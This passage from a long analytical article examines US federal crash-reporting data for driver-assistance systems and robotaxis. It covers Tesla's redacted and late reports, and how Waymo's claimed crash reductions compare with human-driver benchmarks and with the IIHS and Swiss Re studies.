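| Miles driven with Level 2 on | 500 million | 100 million |
| Crashes that meet the criteria | 100 | 50 |
| Crashes the company learns of and reports | 95 | 10 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.19 | 0.10 |
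| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A has more than nine times as many reports as B. Dividing by mileage narrows the gap but still makes A look worse, even though B's cars crash two and a half times as often. Mileage data would therefore not be enough to compare Level 2 systems, but it would make robotaxi reports much more useful, because robotaxi operators detect nearly all their crashes.

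In the real data, Tesla resembles Carmaker A, at least in part. It accounts for roughly 85% of all Level 2 reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, according to Lambert's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026). Lambert, a persistent critic of the company, accepts that this is not necessarily a sign of danger, because Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker's. Tesla's cars also transmit crash data, so Tesla is likely to learn of crashes that another carmaker would miss. The 85% share therefore doesn't show whether Autopilot and FSD are safer or more dangerous than competing systems.

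The data files also contain duplicates and errors. Two companies may still report the same crash if each has different information, and one company may file several versions as it learns more. NHTSA links these reports with an identification number, but the link can fail if a field such as the vehicle's serial number is missing or wrong. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies labeled Level 2 systems as ADS, or the reverse. Early reports may also be incomplete or mistaken. A company must pass on new information that it receives, but it does not have to look for it. Researchers must therefore sort the data before using it, as the IIHS did to study Waymo.

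The reports leave out near misses. If a driverless car runs a red light and another driver swerves out of the way in time, the operator has nothing to report. The same is true if a robotaxi stops in front of an ambulance without touching it. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reported that the Department of Transportation has urged developers to fix that problem, but the SGO data cannot show how often it happens.

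### How Tesla redacted its robotaxi reports

A company may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the name or version of the automation system, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. Everything else becomes public, except for personal information.

Tesla's reports fall into two groups, because its robotaxis in Austin count as ADS, while Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) are Level 2. Tesla at first withheld every crash narrative for its robotaxis. No other ADS operator did so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Waymo, Zoox and others published detailed accounts of each crash. Tesla argued that releasing its narratives would harm it financially, because competitors could use them to judge its progress.

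In May 2026, Tesla filed new versions of its older robotaxi reports with the narratives visible. They describe 17 crashes in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car. Two people had minor injuries, and one of them went to a hospital. In several crashes, another road user hit a stationary Tesla, and in others the Tesla hit a fixed object.

These narratives let readers separate the two kinds of crash, which a bare count does not. Electrek argues that Tesla harmed itself by withholding its narratives, because many showed other drivers at fault. Tesla's argument about competitors was also hard to reconcile with what they were doing, since Waymo published its narratives despite having a larger driverless service to protect.

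### How journalists identified redacted Level 2 crashes

The May release did not cover Autopilot or FSD (Supervised). Lambert found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its Level 2 reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. He also found that virtually all of Tesla's Level 2 reports withheld whether the road was one the system was designed for and which software version the car was running. Without the version, readers usually cannot tell whether a report concerns Autopilot or FSD.

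Enough information remains public to identify some of the crashes. The reports show the city, month, vehicle model, type of road, speed before the crash and time of day, but NHTSA removes the exact date. Lambert's publication, Electrek, searches local news for a fatal crash that matches a report. Its journalists convert the reported time from universal to local time, compare it with the time police gave, and then check the city, the vehicle and whether someone died. Local news had covered these crashes without mentioning driver assistance. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported that an ongoing investigation had identified another three.

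The method is convincing when all the details match, because few fatal Tesla crashes happen in the same city at the same hour of the same month. It works best for deaths, which the press usually covers, and much less well for the thousands of other reports. A match shows only that Tesla reported Autopilot or FSD in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The narrative might show that the driver had already taken over or that another car caused the crash. That kind of context helped Tesla in its robotaxi reports.

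Some confidentiality is defensible. NHTSA receives the full report, so a redaction does not hide a crash from the regulator. Federal law protects trade secrets, and if NHTSA ignored that protection, companies might write less in the narrative or fight the order in court. Publishing the software version for each of several thousand crashes could also help a competitor track which of Tesla's updates worked.

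The case for confidentiality is weakest for the narrative. Consumer Reports accepts that genuine trade secrets may need protection but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely count as one. NHTSA tells companies to bracket the specific words they consider confidential and to keep requests "narrowly tailored", which is hard to reconcile with withholding nearly every narrative. But information in a properly filed request stays confidential until the agency's chief counsel rules on it, so a broad claim can keep a narrative from the public until then.

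### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of the company's reports described crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them. Some reports arrived in a single batch and others gradually. Tesla told the agency that the cause was a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA wanted to find out how many reports were late, why, and whether any were still missing.

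A report filed long after a crash may still meet the deadline, which depends on when the company learned of the crash. Tesla's explanation makes that date harder to establish, since a car may have sent data that nobody at the company processed. Either way, the delay matters because NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and a defect that affects many cars can cause more crashes before the reports arrive. Tesla's count for a recent month may also rise later as delayed reports come in.

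NHTSA says it compares company reports with police reports, news stories and customer complaints to find crashes that companies failed to report. These checks will tend to find serious crashes, and they are least likely to reveal that driver assistance was on when neither the police nor the driver mentioned it.

### The dispute over renewal

The order is due to run until April 2028, but NHTSA also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect the information. OMB last granted approval in March 2023, for three years. NHTSA began the renewal in March 2026 and received 14 comments. Most supported keeping the order, though many also asked for changes.

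Consumer Reports supported renewing the order. To close the gap that the Ford crashes had exposed, it proposed requiring manufacturers that are technically able to receive data from their cars to find and report their crashes. At present, a company that builds a good detection system must file more reports than one that does not, which gives companies a reason not to build one. AAMVA also supported renewal, calling the order the only mechanism of its kind now operating.

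The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected to continuing the order in its current form. It wants NHTSA to drop Level 2 reports, exclude minor damage, and shorten the 30-second window to the five seconds used in European rules. It argues that data without mileage is of little use for analysis, and that a requirement that will soon cover most new cars should go through the full rulemaking process.

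The carmakers have a fair point about the workload. NHTSA assumes that each report takes two hours and that companies will file about 3,700 Level 2 reports a year. But a carmaker must first check whether each crash it hears about qualifies. The alliance notes that carmakers sent NHTSA about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022 under other rules. Not all of them involved cars with driver assistance, but a basic Level 2 system was available on about half of new cars in the 2025 model year, so the work is growing.

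NHTSA still kept the Level 2 reports because they had informed many investigations. It also kept the 30-second window, which allows for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. A five-second window would cover only the last 440 feet at 60 mph, and could miss a crash in which the software created a danger and the driver spent several seconds trying to escape it.

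The agency also did not want to expand the order. It called the SGO an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a program for comparing technologies. It can ask a company for mileage once it has opened an investigation. It argued that collecting mileage or near misses from every company would change the order's purpose and add to the burden.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal replied to this position in a letter to NHTSA, published on June 16 (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They argued that companies use safety statistics to promote their cars while the regulator lacks the data to check them. They asked NHTSA to require mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, along with the data and methods behind any public safety claim. They also wanted reports of traffic violations, sudden stops, interference with emergency vehicles, and incidents involving school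 buses or pedestrians. They asked why NHTSA allowed Tesla to withhold "all details" of its crashes. That overstates what Tesla withholds, but they are right that it withholds the narratives in its Level 2 reports.

The order's design fits NHTSA's description of it, since an agency looking for defects can learn a lot from one unusual crash without knowing how far the fleet drove. NHTSA's argument about burden is weaker for mileage. A robotaxi operator already knows how far its cars drive, as Waymo's published totals show, and reporting one figure per city each month would take far less work than the crash reports.

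The argument is stronger for near misses. NHTSA would have to define how close is too close, and detection would again be uneven, because companies with more sensitive sensors would report more near misses. Some of the senators' other requests avoid these problems, because passing a stopped school bus and blocking a fire engine are fairly distinct events that other people often witness.

In May 2026, NHTSA asked OMB to renew its approval for three years with the order unchanged. The final comment period ran until late June, leaving the decision to OMB. The old approval appears to have lapsed, because NHTSA called it "currently approved" in March but "previously approved" in May, when it asked for a reinstatement. A lapse could matter in a dispute over a fine, because nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid OMB number. In its July 31 notice, NHTSA still described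 crash reporting as a requirement.

NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Sidley notes that the proposed rule may widen what companies have to report. The senators and the carmakers would have another chance to argue over mileage and Level 2 reports during the rulemaking, when NHTSA has said it will also reconsider the 30-second window.

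## How does Waymo calculate that its cars crash less than human drivers?

Waymo publishes its mileage, so anyone can calculate crash rates from its crash reports. Since September 2024, its Safety Impact web page has also compared its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. As of late November, the latest figures ran through June 2026. They cover 271.3 million rider-only miles, during which Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77.

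The 0.67 comes from dividing crashes by miles. The 3.77 is more open to dispute because it is an estimate that depends on several judgments by Waymo's researchers.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers. One covered 7.1 million miles and found an injury-crash rate 80% below the benchmark, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later study of crash types. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and sorted the crashes into eleven types. Safety Impact now applies the same method to nearly five times as many miles as that paper.

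### Which crashes and miles count

Waymo starts with the crash reports it files under the federal order. Regardless of who was at fault, it keeps those in which the car had no human driver, was not parked, and made contact with another vehicle, a person or an object. Police records of human crashes also leave out parked cars and vehicles that had no contact, so the same rule applies to both sets of crashes.

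Waymo then compares four outcomes. The rates are incidents per million miles.

| Outcome | What counts | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | Any injury to anyone in the crash | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag in any vehicle | An airbag went off in any vehicle involved | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag in the car itself | An airbag went off in the Waymo, or in the human-driven car on the other side of the comparison | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
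| Serious injury or worse | Police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo counts injuries to pedestrians and people in other cars the same as injuries to its own passengers. It initially left out crashes in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity, but began including them in October 2024. In the page's release notes, Waymo (2025) credits Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, two outsiders who had examined the data, with prompting some of that month's changes. Waymo also began counting a crash in which a minibike rider fell off and the empty minibike tumbled into a Waymo. The contact with the Waymo hurt nobody, but a database of human crashes would have recorded the rider's injury as part of the same event.

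The page also compared all police-reported crashes until June 2025, when Waymo moved that comparison to a download file. It did so because California's crash database is missing many crashes without injuries, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. A few months later, Waymo dropped the comparison that counted crashes with any damage at all, because the amended federal order no longer covers every minor crash. Both reasons are sound, but the first change also took a less flattering figure off the main page. At 7.1 million miles, Waymo's police-reported crash rate was 55% below the benchmark, compared with 80% for injury crashes.

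Many of the crashes outside the four outcomes are trivial. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

Waymo's cars log their location and check the distance against a rear-wheel odometer, according to *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Waymo staff. The federal order doesn't cover mileage, so readers must largely take Waymo's totals on trust. Even if Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, the injury reduction would be 80% instead of 82%.

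### Why Waymo counts crashed vehicles

Both sides of Waymo's comparison count crashed vehicles, not crashes. Waymo uses a small example to show why.

Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. But two vehicles crashed in those 200 miles, so the crashed-vehicle rate is 1 per 100 miles. Now suppose a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet. Its operator records one crash in 100 miles, which equals the human drivers' crashed-vehicle rate. Comparing the robotaxi's rate with their crash rate of 0.5 would wrongly make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous.

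The national rates for 2022, 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, also differ because one crash can involve several vehicles. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point to several studies that used the wrong unit. They work for Waymo, which looks safer when compared with the higher human rate, but their arithmetic is correct.

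Another option would be to count injured people per mile. Nobody can calculate this for a robotaxi fleet from public data, because the federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash.

### Human drivers on the same streets

Dividing crashes by mileage alone does not make a comparison fair. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the result also depends on how researchers build the benchmark and where each group drives.

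Waymo's benchmarks come from *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, and from later extensions of that paper. The crashes come from state police records for the counties where Waymo operates, and the human mileage comes from government estimates that rely on traffic counts. Both cover only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo's researchers have since added freeway benchmarks in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, but Safety Impact does not yet use them.

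Some parts of a county are much more dangerous than others. Robotaxis go where passengers want to go, which often means dense commercial districts, while private cars drive more of their miles in residential areas. Chen and colleagues therefore divide each county into cells of about half a square mile and calculate a human crash rate for each cell. They average these rates, weighting each cell by Waymo's mileage there:

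Weighted benchmark = (W₁ × H₁ + W₂ × H₂ + …) ÷ (W₁ + W₂ + …)

Here W is Waymo's mileage in a cell and H is the human crash rate in the same cell. The result estimates how often human drivers would crash if they spread their driving across the county the way Waymo does. A made-up city with two areas shows the effect.

| Area | Human crashes per million miles | Share of human miles | Share of Waymo miles |
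|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 6 | 25% | 60% |
| Suburbs | 2 | 75% | 40% |

Human drivers in this city have 3.0 crashes per million miles. Weighting that rate to match Waymo's driving raises it to 4.4. If Waymo's rate were 3.3, it would be 10% higher than the unweighted human rate but 25% lower than the weighted one.

The real effect is smaller than in this example but still large. In data through July 2024, weighting raised the combined injury benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84, or 29%, and the airbag benchmark by 18%. For injury crashes, Chen and colleagues found increases of 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix.

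Weighting does not always help Waymo. Its first driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with a relatively low crash rate, so weighting would have lowered the benchmark at that stage. For serious injuries in Los Angeles, weighting made almost no difference.

The method is also fairly coarse. Half a square mile can contain both a busy main road and quiet side streets, and the federal traffic data lack counts for many local roads. The benchmark is too high if Waymo's routes within a cell are safer than the average human route there, and too low if they are more dangerous.

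### Injuries that never reach the police

Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to account for crashes missing from police records. People sometimes settle a crash without calling the police, even when someone has a minor injury, and NHTSA estimates that police records omit 32% of injury crashes. Waymo's own count is probably much more complete, because the company must report any alleged injury and its cars' sensors record their collisions.

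If 32% of injury crashes are missing, police records contain the other 68%. Dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 gives an estimate of the true rate, which is 47% higher. To remove the correction, a reader can do the reverse:

- The human benchmark without the correction is 3.77 × 0.68, or about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles.
- Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 26% of 2.56.
- Waymo's reduction is therefore about 74% instead of 82%.

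Correcting for under-reporting would raise the 74% figure, because it compares every injury that anyone alleged in a Waymo crash with only the injuries that police recorded in human drivers' crashes.

Some correction is reasonable, but 32% may be wrong for these cities. NHTSA's estimate combines national data from police reports, insurers and a telephone survey, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary from place to place. Waymo's confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty. Based on the published figures, chance alone could put the injury reduction anywhere from roughly 79% to 85%, so removing the correction changes the result more than chance is likely to.

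Waymo applies no such correction to the airbag figures, and its rate of crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle is also 82% below the benchmark. The correction therefore can't be the main reason that Waymo looks safer than human drivers.

### Which cities and crash types account for the difference

Waymo's injury-crash rate is fairly similar from city to city, but the human benchmark varies more than threefold.

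| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower |

At the benchmark rates, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over Waymo's mileage, while Waymo had about 183. San Francisco has a large influence on this result because it accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected human crashes. In the other four areas combined, Waymo's rate is about 73% below the benchmark. The reduction is smallest in Los Angeles, at 65%, and would fall to about 49% without the under-reporting correction.

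San Francisco's injury benchmark is 3.4 times Phoenix's, while its airbag benchmark is only 1.5 times Phoenix's. The reason for this difference is unclear. More of San Francisco's crashes may injure pedestrians and cyclists without setting off an airbag, or police there may record more minor injuries. If differences in recording explain much of the gap, a single national correction will be too large for San Francisco and too small for Phoenix.

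The breakdown by crash type shows where Waymo does best. The figures below are for injury crashes.

| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| Between vehicles moving sideways, as in a lane change | 68 | 12 | 82% lower |
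| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| Secondary crash, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% lower |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% lower |

Almost half of the overall reduction comes from fewer crashes at intersections. Of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, almost half are rear-end crashes. The table doesn't separate crashes in which a Waymo hit another car from those in which another driver hit the Waymo, and Waymo doesn't publish findings of fault, which it considers a legal question.

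The reduction in airbag crashes also depends on which vehicle's airbags are counted. The published rates imply about 80 crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, but only about 13 in which the Waymo's did. The 95% reduction for the Waymo's own airbags therefore mostly concerns protection for its passengers, while the 82% reduction for any vehicle's airbags is more informative about everyone in the crash.

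### What three serious crashes can show

At the benchmark rate for human drivers, 271.3 million miles of driving would lead to about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death. Waymo counts about 3 for its own cars over that distance. The city figures imply that one was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

The 95% interval is wide because there were so few crashes. Waymo calculates it with an exact Poisson method, which gives a range of 0.62 to 8.77 crashes. If the true average over this distance were 0.62, a fleet would have three or more crashes only 2.5% of the time. If it were 8.77, a fleet would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

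| | Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Crashes per million miles | Compared with 58 expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of interval | 0.62 | 0.002 | 99% lower |
| Waymo's count | 3 | 0.011 | 95% lower |
| High end of interval | 8.77 | 0.032 | 85% lower |

This calculation treats the human rate as exact. For percentage differences, Waymo uses a related method that also allows for chance in the human data, but there are so many human crashes that the range would hardly change. Three crashes are therefore enough to show a large reduction, but too few to tell whether it is 90% or 95%.

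Results for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo's chart shows a 100% reduction in Atlanta, where it had no serious-injury crashes. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would average only about two such crashes over the same mileage, and they would have none about 15% of the time by chance.

Waymo may also undercount these crashes because of how it identifies them. It requests a police report only if its federal filing describes the worst injury as serious or fatal. It then counts the crash if the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. A human driver's crash only has to meet the police criterion. If Waymo filed an injury as moderate and the police called it incapacitating, the crash would be missing from Waymo's count. Waymo also marks a crash "unknown" if the police report has not arrived by publication. Three missing crashes would double the count and reduce the difference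 from 95% to 90%.

Waymo's headline figure rose from 92% at about 170 million miles to 94% at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). If Waymo's count of serious crashes had stayed at three, the added miles alone would have produced almost exactly this rise. The rise is therefore not good evidence that the software improved over the period, although a long stretch without another serious crash would be encouraging.

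### A checklist that Waymo helped write

Waymo (2024) said when it launched Safety Impact that the analysis followed the RAVE checklist, short for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist*, made fifteen recommendations for studies that compare driverless cars with a benchmark. They advise researchers to:

- use compatible definitions of a crash, and compare driving under similar conditions
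- choose the option that makes the automated system look less safe when the most accurate one is unclear
- favor outcomes that researchers can measure directly, such as airbag deployments
- state the uncertainty and the limitations of the study
- describe the methods well enough for someone else to repeat the work
- be careful about inferring how a system performs in severe crashes from its record in minor ones.

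The checklist grew out of a two-day meeting of experts in January 2024, according to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024). Four of its fifteen authors, including the lead author, worked for Waymo. Two worked for the IIHS and two for Cruise, then a rival robotaxi developer. The rest came mainly from universities, insurers and research institutes.

Waymo's compliance with the checklist is weaker evidence than an independent body's approval would be, because Waymo's staff helped write the checklist and its researchers assessed their own 56.7-million-mile paper against it. But the checklist's recommendations are ordinary good practice in road safety research, and they helped prompt an international standard that is now in development.

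The checklist also recommends testing how much a result depends on uncertain choices, and Waymo's Safety Impact page is weak on this point. As an example of such a test, Scanlon and colleagues cite the 7.1-million-mile paper, which gave the injury comparison both with and without the under-reporting correction. Safety Impact's main charts show only the corrected version. Waymo put the uncorrected benchmark in a download file, where few readers will look for it.

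As a company collects more data, it has more opportunities to select flattering results. *Building Scientific Consensus*, by Waymo's Scanlon and colleagues, acknowledges this risk and recommends publishing benchmarks before a fleet has driven enough miles to use them. Waymo has published a benchmark for fatal crashes, although it has not yet driven enough miles to report those crashes separately. It also publishes its crash identification numbers and its mileage by cell, so other researchers can repeat the calculation or change its assumptions.

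### Which choices favor Waymo?

| Choice | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| Counting injuries although some Waymo cars have nobody inside | Favors Waymo |
| Requesting police reports only for crashes that Waymo filed as serious or fatal | Favors Waymo |
| Making no adjustment for severe weather in which Waymo does not operate | Slightly favors Waymo |
| Including drunk and distracted people in the human benchmark | Favors Waymo, compared with a benchmark of careful drivers |
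| Making no correction for unreported airbag crashes | Counts against Waymo |
| Making no adjustment for time of day | Counts against Waymo, at least in San Francisco |
| Using one national under-reporting correction for every city | Could go either way |
| Weighting by half-square-mile cells | Could go either way |
| Using human crashes from 2022, as the files published through September 2025 did | Could go either way |
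| Combining all software versions | Could go either way for the cars now on the road |

Waymo's cars often drive empty between trips, which must lower its injury rate somewhat, since a human-driven car always has someone in it who could get hurt. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The second point is persuasive because the reductions in airbag deployments and injuries are almost identical.

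Time of day matters because crash rates tend to be higher at night. In San Francisco, Chen and colleagues found that Waymo drove 41% of its miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24% for human drivers. Adjusting for this alone would have raised the human benchmark by 5% for injury crashes and 16% for airbag crashes. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment because the public mileage data are annual averages. The San Francisco estimate relied on traffic data from 2016, and the researchers had no equivalent data for Phoenix or Los Angeles.

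None of these choices comes close to explaining the whole gap. The human injury benchmark is 5.6 times Waymo's rate. The under-reporting correction multiplies the benchmark by about 1.5, and location weighting multiplied it by about 1.3 in the 2024 data. Both adjustments address real differences, so removing them would be too harsh on Waymo, but its injury rate would still be about two-thirds below the human rate.

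Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of all drivers in the area, including people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. This is the right benchmark for estimating how crash rates would change if robotaxis replaced a typical mix of human driving. It is less useful to a sober, attentive person deciding whether to take a Waymo or drive, since that person probably crashes less often than average.

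Waymo says it cannot readily calculate a crash rate for unimpaired, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. In other research, it compares its software with a model of such a driver. An approximate crash rate may also be possible. *Building Scientific Consensus* describes how a researcher named Goodall used recordings of people's everyday driving to estimate how often a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver would crash. Safety Impact has no such comparison, so its 82% figure doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful human driver.

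## Do independent studies bear out Waymo's figures?

Waymo's own staff did most of the research behind its published crash rates. The most thorough outside check comes from the IIHS, the research body that US car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes (those a reasonable person would report to the police) and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The injury figure is almost the same as the 82% that Waymo reports.

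For these figures, Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for crashes that are not reported to the police. The IIHS instead kept the human rate unchanged and removed the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported.

### How the IIHS sorted the reports

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records that companies had filed under the SGO for crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because Cruise and its owner, General Motors, both reported each Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car. They also dropped two whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

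For each of these incidents, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable. They judged a police report unlikely if someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

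Of the 736 crashes, the researchers judged 80 reportable and another 79 "maybe" reportable. They counted both groups, 22% of the total. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these 159 crashes, 64 of them with no human driver.

Only Waymo had published its mileage, so the researchers compared its 64 crashes in about 50 million miles with police records and federal mileage estimates for human drivers in the same urban areas. They left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate at the time.

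| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

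The overall reduction is 68%, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The Austin figure means very little because it is based on only two Waymo crashes, compared with 1.9 expected for human drivers over the same distance. The overall human rate gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drive most, but weighting it by Waymo's mileage in each area instead lowers the reduction only to 67%.

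The results for individual crash types are based on very few crashes. Waymo's rate of rear-ending other vehicles was 91% lower than the human rate, based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three, and the interval runs from 62% lower to more than three times higher. Waymo's later cyclist figures are much better evidence because they cover more than five times as many miles. The researchers also judged who had contributed most to each of the 64 crashes. They named the Waymo in 5 and thought it might have been the Waymo in another 5.

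### How much depends on the researchers' judgment?

Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes, and the comparison depends heavily on which of them count.

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Clearly or maybe reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

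The last row is not a fair comparison, because it counts every Waymo crash, however minor, but only the human crashes that were reported to police. It does show why someone had to read the crash narratives to judge which Waymo crashes were reportable. Waymo's crash rate would match that of human drivers if about 203 of its crashes were reportable. For that to be true, the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss 139 of the 308 crashes they rejected, and errors on that scale seem unlikely.

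To check their method, the researchers looked at whether the company's report of each crash mentioned police involvement. It did for 68% of the crashes they called reportable, 42% of the "maybe" group and 16% of the rest. They concluded that their method was conservative and had probably counted too many crashes. That is doubtful, because the rejected group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes. The three groups together contain about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. Applying the same percentages to Waymo's driverless crashes gives about 83 instead of 64, and a reduction of 59%. The true reduction could be larger, because police may be more likely to come when a robotaxi crashes.

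The injury result has a similar weakness. Across all companies, the researchers rejected 34 (45%) of the 75 crashes in which a company had reported a minor, moderate or serious injury. NHTSA estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. If the researchers had rejected only 32%, Waymo's injury reduction would be roughly 77% instead of 81%.

Waymo told Claims Journal that the IIHS study "confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses" (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026). The closest match in time is Waymo's 56.7-million-mile paper, which found 79% fewer injury crashes. The percentage reductions are similar even though the underlying crash rates differ, because Waymo's latest injury-crash rates for its own cars and for human drivers are both about two and a half times the IIHS's. Waymo includes minor injuries that the IIHS left out, and it adjusts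 the human rate upward.

### Why is San Francisco 35% in one study and 90% in another?

In San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes, while the IIHS reports a 35% reduction in all police-reportable crashes. The difference is much smaller when only the injury crashes in the IIHS data are compared with Waymo's figure.

| San Francisco | IIHS, all reportable crashes | IIHS, injury crashes | Waymo, injury crashes |
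|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2022 to 2024 | 2022 to 2024 | Through June 2026 |
| Waymo miles | 16.0 million | 16.0 million | 82.4 million |
| Human drivers compared | Whole urban area, including Oakland | Whole urban area, including Oakland | Weighted toward places where Waymo drives |
| Correction for unreported crashes | No | No | Yes |
| Waymo rate | 1.56 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Human rate | 2.40 | 1.28 | 6.71 |
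| Difference | 35% lower | 76% lower | 90% lower |

The 35% reduction is probably an underestimate because California's police records lack many crashes without injuries. In the IIHS data, 53% of human drivers' crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Part of that difference comes from Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting a crash, $300 instead of $1,000. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) also cautioned that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on 25 crashes, and its 95% interval runs from a 4% to a 58% reduction.

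The rest of the gap, from 76% to 90%, comes mainly from the human benchmark, which is 5.2 times as high in Waymo's analysis as in the IIHS's. The correction for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and weighting by location raised San Francisco's benchmark by a factor of about 1.4 in the 2024 data. That leaves a factor of roughly 2.6. Geography is the most likely explanation for the bulk of it, because Waymo operated mainly within the city of San Francisco, while the IIHS used a region with many quieter places. The IIHS researchers also noticed that the federal mileage estimate for the area changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of a data error.

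Waymo's benchmark describes the streets its cars use better than the IIHS's does, but it requires more assumptions and is harder for an outsider to reproduce.

### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police records or on anyone's reading of crash narratives. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, has done two studies with Waymo. They count third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks payment for damage or injury they blame on another vehicle's driver or operator. The results are therefore a better guide to responsibility than a count of all crashes.

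Waymo (2023) announced the first study, which covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and the Phoenix area. Waymo had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, 76% fewer than the 3.26 for privately owned cars in the same zip codes. It had no injury claims. The sample was small, however. Waymo's property damage rate works out to three claims, and its true injury claim rate could still have been as high as about one per million miles.

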